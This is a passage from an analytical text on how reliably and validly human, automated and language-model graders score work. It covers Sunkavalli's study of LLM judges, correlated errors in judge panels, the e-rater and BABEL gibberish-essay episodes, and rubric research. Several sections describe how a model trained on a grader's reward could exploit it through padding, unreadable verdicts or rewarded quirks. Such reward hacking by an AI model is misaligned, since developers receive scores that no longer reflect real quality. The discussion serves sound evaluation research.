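*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the fullest application of these methods to model graders. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are graded on five criteria for a total of 1,000 points. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition, each already graded by two trained people. Each model scored each of its essays three times. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

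On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient grader, Meta's Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. This 219-point difference is more than a full step on each of the five criteria. All twelve graders had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation would not have seen how much they differed in strictness.

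The correlations are probably too low, because nobody knows how many people produced each Brazilian score or how reliable they were. On the English essays, the best model graders correlated .51 to .69 with a trained rater, compared with .62 to .77 for a second trained rater. The severity result is firmer. On the English essays, the model graders' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1%. The standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large for the models as for the two raters, so the models' wider spread isn't only due to there being eleven of them.

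Severity also depended on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the order of the graders from lenient to strict changed considerably with the English rubric but hardly at all with the Portuguese one. The models were strictest on the best essays in two of the four English sets and on the weakest essays in another, so subtracting the same number from all of a grader's scores can't correct the problem.

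Severity changed between versions of the same model. The table shows the average shift on the Brazilian essays and the quadratic weighted kappa against the human scores.

| Change of version | Shift in average score | Kappa before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .32, .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .36, .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .36, .35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .18, .33 |
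| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | .38, .38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions, even within one company's models. Because Sunkavalli used every model through one hosting platform, a change in the platform's software could have contributed. The provider also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so only eleven models scored the English essays.

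Changing versions may matter less when the grader only picks the better of two answers, because being equally strict with both doesn't affect which one it picks. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four successive MiniMax models on four sets of judgments, three of which were choices between two answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive releases, and none of the changes was reliable. But these were different models on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

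Several of Sunkavalli's hypotheses failed. One predicted that correcting for severity would change which graders agreed most with people. The largest reversal was .029 of kappa, far below the .107 that chance could produce, although the test was too weak to detect a moderate effect. Another predicted "silent drift", in which a new version of a grader changes severity but leaves agreement the same, but agreement changed in four of the five cases. Judging by the table, this was probably because nearly all the graders were too strict, so kappa rose when a new version was more lenient and fell when it was stricter.

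Sunkavalli had also predicted that model graders would be as accurate as a second trained person. The best of them reached that accuracy on only one of the four English sets. Running the same grader again didn't help much, since nine of the twelve already had a reliability of at least .80 from a single run. More runs only gave a more precise estimate of a score that was wrong in the same direction.

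A pre-registered test narrowly supported the prediction that model graders show more halo than people, but it compared models grading the Brazilian essays with people grading English ones. When Sunkavalli had the models score the English essays on the same traits, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as any of the models. Sunkavalli considers the question open.

Sunkavalli tested three remedies after the main study, so the evidence for them is more exploratory. In the first, people score a set of anchor essays, and the developer shifts the grader's scores by the average difference between the human scores and the grader's. With 10 anchors, the typical error on other Brazilian essays fell from 191 points to 167. It fell to 162 with 30 anchors and to 160 with 100. Most of the possible gain came from the first 10 essays, but a large error remained because the shift doesn't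 correct a grader's reactions to particular essays.

The anchors helped much more with pass marks. Judged against the human scores, with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. A grader that still gets about a quarter of essays wrong shouldn't decide alone who passes.

To detect a change of version, Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same 20 essays. This would catch each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. The third remedy was to score each criterion in a separate call, so the grader couldn't carry its marks from one criterion to the next. This roughly halved halo among the six cheapest models, from .31 to .16, but required five calls per essay instead of one.

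### When graders share their errors

Adding different graders looks like a better use of money than running one grader repeatedly, and Sunkavalli's variance estimates seem to confirm this. For ranking essays on the same prompt, they imply a reliability of .77 for three runs of one grader, .88 for one run each of three graders, and .97 for one run each of all twelve. But the true score here includes any mistake such models share.

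To find out how much a panel really adds, researchers compare its members' errors with an outside standard. If n graders make errors of variance σ², and any two graders' errors correlate r, the error of their average has the variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent graders would achieve the same variance with a smaller number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is 0, this equals n. When r is above 0, it never exceeds 1/r, however many graders there are. Here r is the correlation between the graders' errors, so a high value means that they make the same mistakes. The Spearman-Brown formula has a similar denominator, but its r is the correlation between scores, where a high value is desirable.

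Kohli (2026) measured how strongly graders' errors correlate in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. Counting the majority label as correct, Kohli found an average correlation of .39 between the models' errors. The nine graders were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × .39), or 2.2, independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

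The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped. Without correct labels, a developer can't tell which member is best, so a panel may still be the safer choice, but even a unanimous vote is weak evidence that the answer is right.

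The choice of items could explain part of this result, because many of them divide people, and a model that sides with the minority on an ambiguous sentence hasn't clearly made an error. But the effective number was still 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test of choosing between two answers where the right choice was known. Ten people's labels on the same three sets of sentences were worth roughly four to six independent votes, so people also share errors, but less than the models do. All of these tasks have a fixed set of possible verdicts, so the correlation may differ for essays or advice.

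Choosing models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Claude and Gemini had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair in Kohli's panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found correlated errors across companies when newer models chose between two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of .56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders.

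Adding five small open models to six frontier ones made the errors more independent, raising the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But on that test the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second test, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Because the effective number measures only independence, a developer who maximizes it may add graders whose errors are independent but too frequent.

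Repeated runs of the same model share the most errors. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of .94 to .97 between runs of the same Qwen3 model, and .66 to .71 for MiniMax models. Five runs were therefore equivalent to barely more than one independent grader for Qwen3 and about 1.3 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one run and 48.2% with a majority vote of five.

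### When severity matters to training

A constant offset cancels out of GRPO's advantages, so the 219-point range among Sunkavalli's graders would not by itself affect training. A grader that compresses its scores evenly into a narrow part of the scale would not affect training either, because the formula also divides by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division, so the offset still cancels but a grader with compressed scores has less influence on the model.

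With a pass mark, the grader's strictness affects what the model learns. Suppose that four of the 16 replies to the reader on warfarin deserve a 9, four an 8, four a 7 and four a 6, and that a reply earns a reward of 1 if it scores at least 7. With an accurate grader, twelve replies pass with an advantage of +0.58, and the four weakest get −1.73. A grader who is two points stricter passes only the four best, which get +1.73 while the others get −0.58. This unintentionally shifts training from pushing the model away from the worst replies to pulling it towards the best. If the grader is four points too strict, every reply fails, so the model learns nothing.

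Severity also matters when different graders score replies in the same group. Suppose all 16 replies are equally good, but a lenient grader gives eight of them an 8 and a strict one gives the rest a 6. The first eight get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If replies are assigned to graders at random, this is only random error. But if long replies go to the lenient grader, perhaps because the strict one can't read as much text, the model learns to write long replies.

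A panel in which everyone scores every reply avoids this, as long as no scores go missing. If one grader gives a reply an 8 and a stricter one gives it a 5, the average is 6.5, but it becomes 8 when the software can't read the second verdict. Such failures may not be random. In Zhu's experiment, 30 of the 210 sets of verdicts were unreadable, and all 30 came from three of the 15 questions. A model that learned to write replies that made the strict grader's verdicts unreadable would earn a higher reward. Subtracting each grader's average for the group of replies before combining the scores removes this advantage.

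Switching to a new version of the grader does no harm within a group if the new version scores the whole group. But a developer who tracks the average reward over a training run could mistake a stricter version's lower scores for a decline in the model. Changing the grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, for example, would make the same essays seem 133 points worse. Correcting each version with 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to almost nothing on average.

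The graders' general severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in Sunkavalli's Brazilian scores, and their severity on particular prompts accounted for another 1.0%. Both would cancel within a group of answers to one question. A further 7.8% was random variation between runs. Individual graders' reactions to particular essays accounted for 14.3%. These reactions would not cancel, and they would recur whenever the same grader scored similar work, so a trained model could learn to produce whatever triggers them. The essays themselves accounted for 56.7%, which includes both real differences in quality and reactions that all twelve graders share. Comparing the graders with one another can't separate the two.

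## Whether a score measures the right thing: lessons of automated essay scoring

Graders can agree with one another, and give the same scores again a month later, even when they are all responding to something other than the quality of the work. A score is valid if it reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions people base on a score, so a score can be valid for one purpose but not another.

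Messick describes two ways validity fails. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment leaves out part of the quality it is supposed to measure (the "construct"). In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to that quality systematically affects scores. It can lower them, as when a science test in difficult English penalizes someone who knows the science. It can also raise them, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know. Messick calls this second effect "construct-irrelevant easiness". A trained model exploits it when it learns to earn undeserved credit.

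Suppose a school dictates 50 words for its pupils to spell and calls this a test of writing. Two markers would agree on almost every word, and a retest a week later would rank the pupils in much the same order, so the test is very reliable. It's a valid test of spelling, but as a test of writing it omits argument and organization. The marks would probably still correlate with teachers' grades for essays, because pupils who read a lot tend to spell well and write well. But once pupils learned what the test rewarded, they could raise their marks by memorizing word lists, without writing any better.

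*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as an argument whose steps someone has to state and defend. The scoring step is the claim that the grader applied the criteria properly to this piece of work. Generalization is the claim that the score would be similar with other graders or tasks, and extrapolation is the claim that it reflects how well the person does the real activity. The last step is to justify the decision based on the score. Reliability statistics mainly support generalization. The spelling test fails at extrapolation, and greater agreement between markers would not fix that.

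### Scoring essays without understanding them

Ellis Page developed the first automated essay scoring in the 1960s, on computers that could not judge what a sentence meant. He therefore separated the quality he wanted to assess, which he called a "trin" (for intrinsic), from a "prox", a measurable variable that approximates it and is now usually called a proxy. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes an example from Page's 1966 article in which the trin is diction, or aptness of word choice. Students with better diction tend to use less common words, so the prox is a count of the words that don't appear on a list of common ones.

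The best-documented descendant of Page's program is e-rater. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, has used it since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. "Organization" compares the essay with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion, and "development" is the average length of those parts. Two more features measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays people scored high or low on the same question.

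The program combines the features in a weighted sum:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Each z is a feature of the essay, measured in standard deviations above or below average. The constants a and b give the scores the same mean and spread as a human rater's. The weights w can come from expert judgment, but they usually come from regression, which finds the weights that best predict the scores people gave to a set of essays.

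Organization (the number of parts in an essay) and development (the average length of those parts) generally received the largest weights. Multiplying the two gives the essay's length, so together they carry much of the information in a word count, even though the designers tried to keep each feature fairly independent of length. The two features that depend on the topic had only 15% of the weight on average. None of the features measures whether a claim is true or whether one sentence follows from another.

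The omission was hardly noticeable in the scores of ordinary essays. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) compared e-rater with trained raters on two kinds of GRE essay. When test takers argued for their own position, e-rater's scores correlated .79 with a rater's, while two raters' scores correlated .74 with each other. When they criticized someone else's argument, the correlation was .76 between e-rater and a rater and .79 between two raters.

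E-rater can agree with a human rater more closely than a second rater does because it adds little random error of its own. In classical test theory, a rater whose reliability is .74 correlates √.74, or .86, with the true score, which is the average that many similar raters would give. If e-rater's errors are unrelated to that rater's, its correlation of .79 with the rater implies a correlation of .79/.86, or about .92, with the true score. So on these essays e-rater predicted the consensus of human raters better than a single trained rater could.

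Attali and Burstein didn't consider agreement with human raters sufficient. They point out that a program that considers only essay length can agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another, but is clearly not valid. They preferred to check whether a student's scores on two different essays matched. For nearly 2,000 school students, e-rater's scores on the two essays correlated .59, about the same as the average of two human raters (.58). This is useful evidence of reliability, but a program that considers only length could also pass this check, since a student who pads one essay will probably pad the next.

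### The 2012 competition

The strongest public claim for automated scoring came from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which the Hewlett Foundation sponsored. Nine scoring engines, mostly from testing companies, graded student writing from six US states. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported in 2012 that the engines' scores were similar to human graders', and newspapers wrote that machines could grade as well as experts.

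*Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024) reanalyses the published figures. Perelman, who directed university writing programs for three decades, is a long-standing opponent of machine scoring, but most of the paper's objections can be checked against the numbers. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The second set of essays has two rows because readers scored it once for content and style and once for grammar and spelling.

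| Essay set | Two human readers | Median engine | Best engine | Score that the engines had to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .73 | .78 | .82 | Sum of two readers |
| 2, content and style | .80 | .70 | .74 | First reader alone |
| 2, grammar and spelling | .76 | .66 | .69 | First reader alone |
| 3 | .77 | .72 | .75 | Higher of two readers |
| 4 | .85 | .76 | .81 | Higher of two readers |
| 5 | .74 | .81 | .82 | Higher of two readers |
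| 6 | .74 | .76 | .81 | Higher of two readers |
| 7 | .72 | .77 | .84 | Sum of two readers |
| 8 | .61 | .68 | .73 | Two readers combined, sometimes a third |

The median engine is ahead of the human readers in five of the nine rows. But as the last column shows, the study compared the readers with each other and compared the engines with a final score derived from the readers' scores. On four sets, that final score was the higher of the two readers' scores. An engine can learn to match such a score by rounding up in doubtful cases, while a reader who is trying to score accurately has no reason to round up.

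Perelman accepts the final scores on sets 1, 7 and 8 as fair to the readers. They still favoured the engines, because a sum of two readers' scores, like an average, is easier to correlate with than a single score. If two readers correlate r, a third reader of the same quality would correlate

r / √((1 + r)/2)

with the sum of their scores. On sets 1, 7 and 8 this comes to .78, .78 and .68, and the median engine's correlations were .80, .78 and .70. So on these sets the typical engine did about as well as a third reader, and its apparent lead mostly disappears.

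Set 2 is the only one where the engines and a human reader had to match the same person's score, and the human reader did better than every engine on both scales. One set isn't conclusive, and Perelman notes that the study reported no tests of statistical significance. He says Shermis told a reporter that major vendors had agreed to take part only if the study left out such tests.

On sets 3 to 6, readers graded how well students had understood a text, not how well they wrote. One question asked what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in letting airships dock there, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable answers. Perelman suggests that a program could do very well on this question by counting key phrases.

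The engines probably did as well as an additional human reader on several essay sets and worse on others. Students had written these essays for people to grade, so even a match on every set couldn't have shown what would happen if students wrote for the engines.

### Essays written for the program

ETS had tested that more than a decade earlier. For *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing specialists, linguists and students to each write some essays that e-rater would score higher than they deserved and others that it would score lower. The participants were told how the program worked, including some of the cue words it looked for. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer was attempting, determined the scores the essays deserved.

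The 27 writers produced 63 essays. Twenty-six of the 30 meant to score too high did so, eight of them by two points or more on the six-point scale, but only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low did. The two most effective tricks were repeating the same paragraphs several times and repeating one paragraph with a new first sentence and a few changed words. Rambling essays and essays with faulty logic also scored too high if they contained relevant words and complex sentences.

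It makes sense that a grader that relies on proxies is easier to push into scoring an essay too high than too low. A writer can raise the score just by adding the features the program counts. Getting a score that is too low means writing a good essay without those features, which is harder because good writing usually has many of them.

The two readers' scores on these essays correlated .82, slightly better than on ordinary GRE essays. E-rater's scores correlated .42 with one reader's and .37 with the other's, about half of what a later version achieved on ordinary essays. The readers could still tell good essays from bad when the writers were trying to deceive the program, and e-rater largely couldn't. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not grade accurately as the only grader in an important test.

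In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built a program that did the same with no understanding at all, which answered the possible objection that ordinary students couldn't match these expert writers. The Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One essay includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The group built BABEL in four weeks, mostly from published descriptions of e-rater's features, and it earned high scores from all four engines they could access.

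On an ETS practice site for the GRE, e-rater scored 38 BABEL essays. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists the score and length of each. Sixteen received a 6, the highest possible, and none received less than a 4. Grouping the list by length gives a clear pattern:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558 to 858 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
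| 896 to 998 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

All but two of the top scores went to essays of at least 950 words, close to the site's limit of 1,000. Every essay was meaningless, so better ideas can't explain the longer ones' higher scores. Perelman made the longer essays by mixing the paragraphs of two BABEL essays on the same keywords, so they had more paragraphs as well as more words. At least one of the essays received automatic praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

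These were practice scores. In the real GRE a human rater also reads every essay, and would presumably have stopped all of them.

### A detector for BABEL

ETS researchers replied four years later in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from three high-stakes tests and confirmed the problem. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar gave lower scores on some tasks, but still far higher than the essays deserved.

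Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from sincere ones with similar e-rater scores, using only the features that e-rater already computed. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays that were not in its training data.

This was possible because BABEL essays were far outside the normal range on several features. Their vocabulary was so rare that their scores on that feature did not overlap with those of sincere essays. A weighted sum gives more credit for higher values of a desirable feature, so the rare words had raised the essays' grades. The classifier could learn that sincere essays do not have such extreme values.

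A detector is useful only if it rarely flags honest students' essays. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real tests and report that it flagged 76. Their breakdown by task adds up to 90, with 76 in a single task, but either total is about two in 10,000. Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. In practice a flagged essay would go to a human reader, so a mistaken flag would do little harm.

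Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't arise, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can learn to write longer essays, memorize rare words and use pairs of adverbs where one would do, and a detector for BABEL's output won't catch them. Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They write that they addressed only one kind of gaming, and that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify.

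It is less clear how much ordinary students gain from the strategy. Cahill and colleagues cite an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman fairly objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, but BABEL doesn't show the effect of using the strategy moderately either.

*Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because their students memorize long passages. A human reader may recognize these passages as slightly off topic, but e-rater rewards their grammar and structure. If the researchers are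 right, students were already writing for e-rater, and a BABEL detector would not catch their essays because they were not nonsense.

The same evaluation found a difference in the other direction for African American test takers, whom e-rater scored up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than people did on one type of essay. An average over all test takers hid both differences. Partly because of these differences, ETS chose to use e-rater only as a check. The human score stood if e-rater's score was within half a point of it, and otherwise a second person read the essay. By 2020, according to Perelman, the ETS website described averaging the human and e-rater scores when they closely agreed.

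### Why agreement with experts doesn't justify replacing them

The case for automated graders, from Page's program to current model graders, usually has the same form:

1. For this kind of work, expert judgment is the best standard available.
2. On a sample of work, the grader agrees with an expert as closely as a second expert does.
3. So on that sample, the grader's scores are as good as the second expert's.
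4. The work that the grader will score in use resembles the sample.
5. So the grader can replace the expert.

Premise 1 is reasonable but weaker than it looks. ETS itself has noted that researchers know little about how raters think, which undermines confidence in a program built to imitate their scores. Someone who accepts expert judgment as the standard may still want to know which parts of it the program has copied.

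Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two premises. A word count can come close to satisfying premise 2, but nobody thinks it grades as well as a reader. Equal agreement doesn't mean two graders make the same errors. If the sample is all anyone needs to grade, though, the difference may be tolerable. A school district that wants the average score of 10,000 old essays could reasonably use an engine that matched the district's readers on a random 1,000 of them.

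Premise 4 is where the argument fails for tests and for training. Suppose that a proxy P is the sum of the quality Q and everything else that affects the proxy, U:

P = Q + U

If Q and U are unrelated and Q has a variance of 1, the correlation between proxy and quality is

1 / √(1 + variance of U)

Among sincere writers, U might have a variance of 0.5, since some good writers are brief and some poor ones like long words. The correlation is then .82. If some writers learn to add length and rare words deliberately and others don't, the variance of U might rise to 5, and the correlation falls to .41. These numbers are invented, but the fall is similar to the one Powers and colleagues observed. The grader's formula and the spread of quality are the same in both cases, and only the writers' reasons for using the features have changed.

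Acting on the conclusion also helps to make premise 4 false. While a person reads every essay, a student who writes elegant nonsense will fail, so few try it. Once a machine replaces that person, students no longer have this reason to avoid it. The agreement between human and machine scores that justified the replacement came from essays by students who still had to satisfy a human reader.

Human experts have weaknesses too, and students have always written to please them. A rater who sees a memorized template for the first time often gives the writer the benefit of the doubt. But people can notice when a trick spreads. Perelman recounts a case from Brooklyn College in which readers found a whole batch of placement essays with the same connecting words ("however", "accordingly", "therefore") in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. A program that scores each essay separately can't detect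 this kind of repetition, and neither can a model grader that sees one answer at a time.

Developers can repair the argument by measuring agreement on work written to please the grader. The 2001 study did this with 27 people and 63 essays, and revealed something about e-rater that hundreds of thousands of ordinary essays had not. Training pushes a model toward high scores far more persistently than any of those participants pursued them, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement as the model's answers change.

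### Language models as essay graders

Current language models read the whole essay and the scoring instructions, so they don't need a fixed list of proxies. They can explain what a passage means or point out that it is meaningless. If asked whether a pure BABEL essay makes sense, a strong 2026 model should easily recognize it as gibberish.

Model graders that can recognize nonsense do not show correspondingly higher agreement with human raters. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, which came from the 2012 competition, the best model graders' scores correlated with a trained rater's at .51 to .69. The median engines of 2012 had reached .67 to .81, depending on the essay set. The comparison is loose, because those engines had been trained on scored essays for each question and were often compared with a combined score. Still, it suggests that programs that couldn't recognize nonsense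 agreed with human scores at least as closely as models that can. A developer who chose between them by agreement alone might choose the one that is easier to fool.

A model grader may recognize nonsense and still not penalize it. Suppose a rubric has separate criteria for varied vocabulary, transitions between paragraphs and a conclusion. A BABEL essay could meet the first two. Whether it fails overall then depends on how much weight, if any, the rubric gives to making sense.

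Partial failures are a more realistic danger than gibberish. A fluent paragraph may support nothing, or an answer may mention a required point without making it. In Zhu's experiment with short science answers, nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors gave undeserved credit. That was a small model on one task, and the answers weren't attempts to deceive it. But e-rater's errors in 2001 also gave undeserved credit, and a writer or a trained model can exploit errors of that kind.

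Length also remains a problem, at least for reward models trained on human preferences, as Gunjal and colleagues point out. It is harder to tell how much of any model grader's score is due to length alone. Longer answers often contain more of what the reader needs, so a correlation between length and score doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

The better method is to change only the length. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, in which Higgins and Heilman (2014) tested three open-source engines that scored short answers. Higgins and Heilman altered real answers in ways a student might, by making them longer, reusing words from the question or inserting general academic vocabulary. Some changes had large effects, which varied greatly between engines. Nobody could have predicted an engine's weaknesses from its design alone.

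The same test works on a language model used as a grader. A developer could take replies to the reader who asked about ibuprofen and warfarin, add to each a paragraph that repeats its advice in other words, and have the model score both versions. The padding adds nothing for the reader, so any average rise in score is credit for length.

Even a small rise would matter in training. Suppose the padding adds 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. If the scores of 16 replies to the same question have a standard deviation of 0.5, padding one reply raises its advantage by about 0.6. But the same 0.3 points would barely change the grader's correlation with experts across a sample of replies whose scores span most of the scale.

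## Written criteria and side-by-side comparison

Human graders reward padding and polish too, and examiners have long looked for ways to keep graders focused on the quality of the work. One way is to give graders a rubric that describes what earns each score. In another, called comparative judgment, the grader sees two pieces of work and picks the better one instead of scoring them.

### Building a rubric

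According to *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010), a rubric needs criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a rule for turning the judgments into a score. With an analytic rubric, the grader judges each criterion separately and usually adds up the points. With a holistic rubric, the grader picks the general description of a grade that best fits the whole work. A guide from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) recommends analytic rubrics for judging individuals and describes holistic ones as cheaper for large surveys where only the group's results matter. A training reward applies to a single answer, so an analytic rubric seems the better fit.

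Rubrics can be general or task-specific. A general criterion such as "Supports its claims with relevant evidence" applies to almost any essay, but each grader has to decide what counts as relevant. A task-specific rubric lists the evidence to look for, which leaves graders less to interpret. However, someone has to write new criteria for every question, so developers often have language models write them.

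Most rubrics have three to five levels. More levels help only if the descriptions let graders tell neighbouring ones apart. Moskal and Leydens (2000), in *Scoring Rubric Development*, describe a mathematics task in which one girl lists 3.41 to 3.49 as all the numbers between 3.4 and 3.5, and another says there are more. Pupils have to decide who is right and explain why. A grader who looked only at the choice would give full marks to pupils who pick the right girl but whose explanation implies that the list of numbers ends somewhere. Those pupils belong in the middle of the rubric's three levels.

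Moskal and Leydens recommend writing down the purposes of an assessment and matching each criterion to one of them. A purpose with no criterion goes unmeasured, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, and a criterion with no purpose rewards something irrelevant. This check can catch both faults before grading begins. The teacher then collects anchor papers, which are scored answers that show where one level ends and the next begins. Other teachers use the rubric and the anchors to score a sample. Where their scores differ, they discuss why and revise the wording.

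Real rubrics are often poorly worded. The one used in Rezaei and Lovorn's *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (2010) closely resembled rubrics at their own college of education. It gave up to 25 points for understanding the material, and the top level required "confidence with all material which leads to strong, convincing, consistent argument". Graders can easily disagree about what is convincing, and a fluent writer can sound confident without understanding the subject.

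The students' question was about globalization, and one part asked them to explain outsourcing and offshoring. A more usable criterion for that part might be:

| Points | What the essay does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Explains neither term |
| 1 | Explains only one correctly, or treats them as the same thing |
| 2 | Explains that outsourcing moves work to another company and offshoring moves it to another country |
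| 3 | Also explains how globalization made at least one of them easier or cheaper |

A note would tell graders to ignore spelling here, because spelling has its own criterion. The new criterion is better because a grader can point to the sentence that earned the points, so two graders who disagree can look at the same sentence and find out why. But it is useless for any other question, and a student who has memorized two definitions can get 2 points without understanding much.

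### What rubrics do for human graders

In 2007 Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if the rubrics are analytic and topic-specific and graders get sample answers or training. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes judgments valid. As with the spelling test, close agreement among graders doesn't show that they are looking for the right things.

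Rezaei and Lovorn tested whether a rubric would stop graders from being swayed by surface errors. They prepared two answers to the globalization question. One was a polished text by professional writers that didn't address most of the question and cited no sources. The other covered every part and cited sources, but the researchers had inserted 20 spelling and grammar errors. Education and business students, many of them new teachers, each graded one of the answers, first without the rubric and then with it. The table shows the average scores with the rubric.

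| Criterion | Maximum | Polished essay that missed the question | Error-filled essay that answered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization and clarity | 25 | 16.55 | 13.52 |
| Understanding and argument | 25 | 17.86 | 15.43 |
| Goals and implications of globalization | 25 | 18.15 | 16.05 |
| Sources | 15 | 8.65 | 9.29 |
| Spelling, grammar and mechanics | 10 | 7.00 | 4.47 |
| Total | 100 | 68.21 | 58.77 |

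The polished essay won by more than nine points, but only about 2.5 of them came from the criterion for mechanics. There seems to have been a halo effect, because most of the other points came from criteria unrelated to spelling, including the one meant to check whether the essay answered the question.

The size of the gap is doubtful, though. Rezaei and Lovorn give the number of participants as 326, but their four groups add up to 336, and the scores in the table come from 467. The graders the paper doesn't account for all scored the polished essay. In the four groups the paper describes, the gap is only about four points, and the business students rated the two essays almost equally. Some graders may also have had good reason to mark down the error-filled essay's argument, because its answer about information technology lists fads such as Pokémon and Sudoku.

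A precise criterion only helps if the grader checks the work against it. The polished essay had no citations, yet graders gave it an average of 8.65 out of 15 points for sources, and at least one gave it 22. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a similar error in Zhu's experiment.

Graders also disagreed more when they used the rubric. Among the education students who graded the polished essay, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 10.5 to 15.1, and it rose in the other three groups as well. Everyone used the rubric second, so rereading the essays may account for part of the change. Hardly any graders had training in this rubric, which was general and vague in places. The experiment is good evidence that handing out a rubric isn't enough, but weak evidence about how well a topic-specific rubric would work for trained graders.

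*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) collected 93 passages of criticism from 27 publications and examined the evidence behind them. With a few exceptions, that evidence was neither direct nor strong, and several critics relied on anecdotes or their own experience. According to Campbell and Bokhove's summary of the review in *Revitalising rubrics*, studies tend to find that students use rubrics to understand what teachers expect and to improve their work, contrary to the common complaint that students write to satisfy the criteria instead of trying to write well.

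That defence applies mainly to teaching. Panadero and Jonsson object that critics tend to assume high-stakes grading, and Campbell and Bokhove argue that most of the remaining criticisms largely disappear if teachers use rubrics for feedback during the work. Students who use a rubric that way usually have other reasons to write well, such as interest in the subject or respect for the teacher, whereas a model trained on a rubric reward is optimized only for the score. So the criticisms that seem weakest in a classroom could still apply to training.

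### Merits and faults that the list did not foresee

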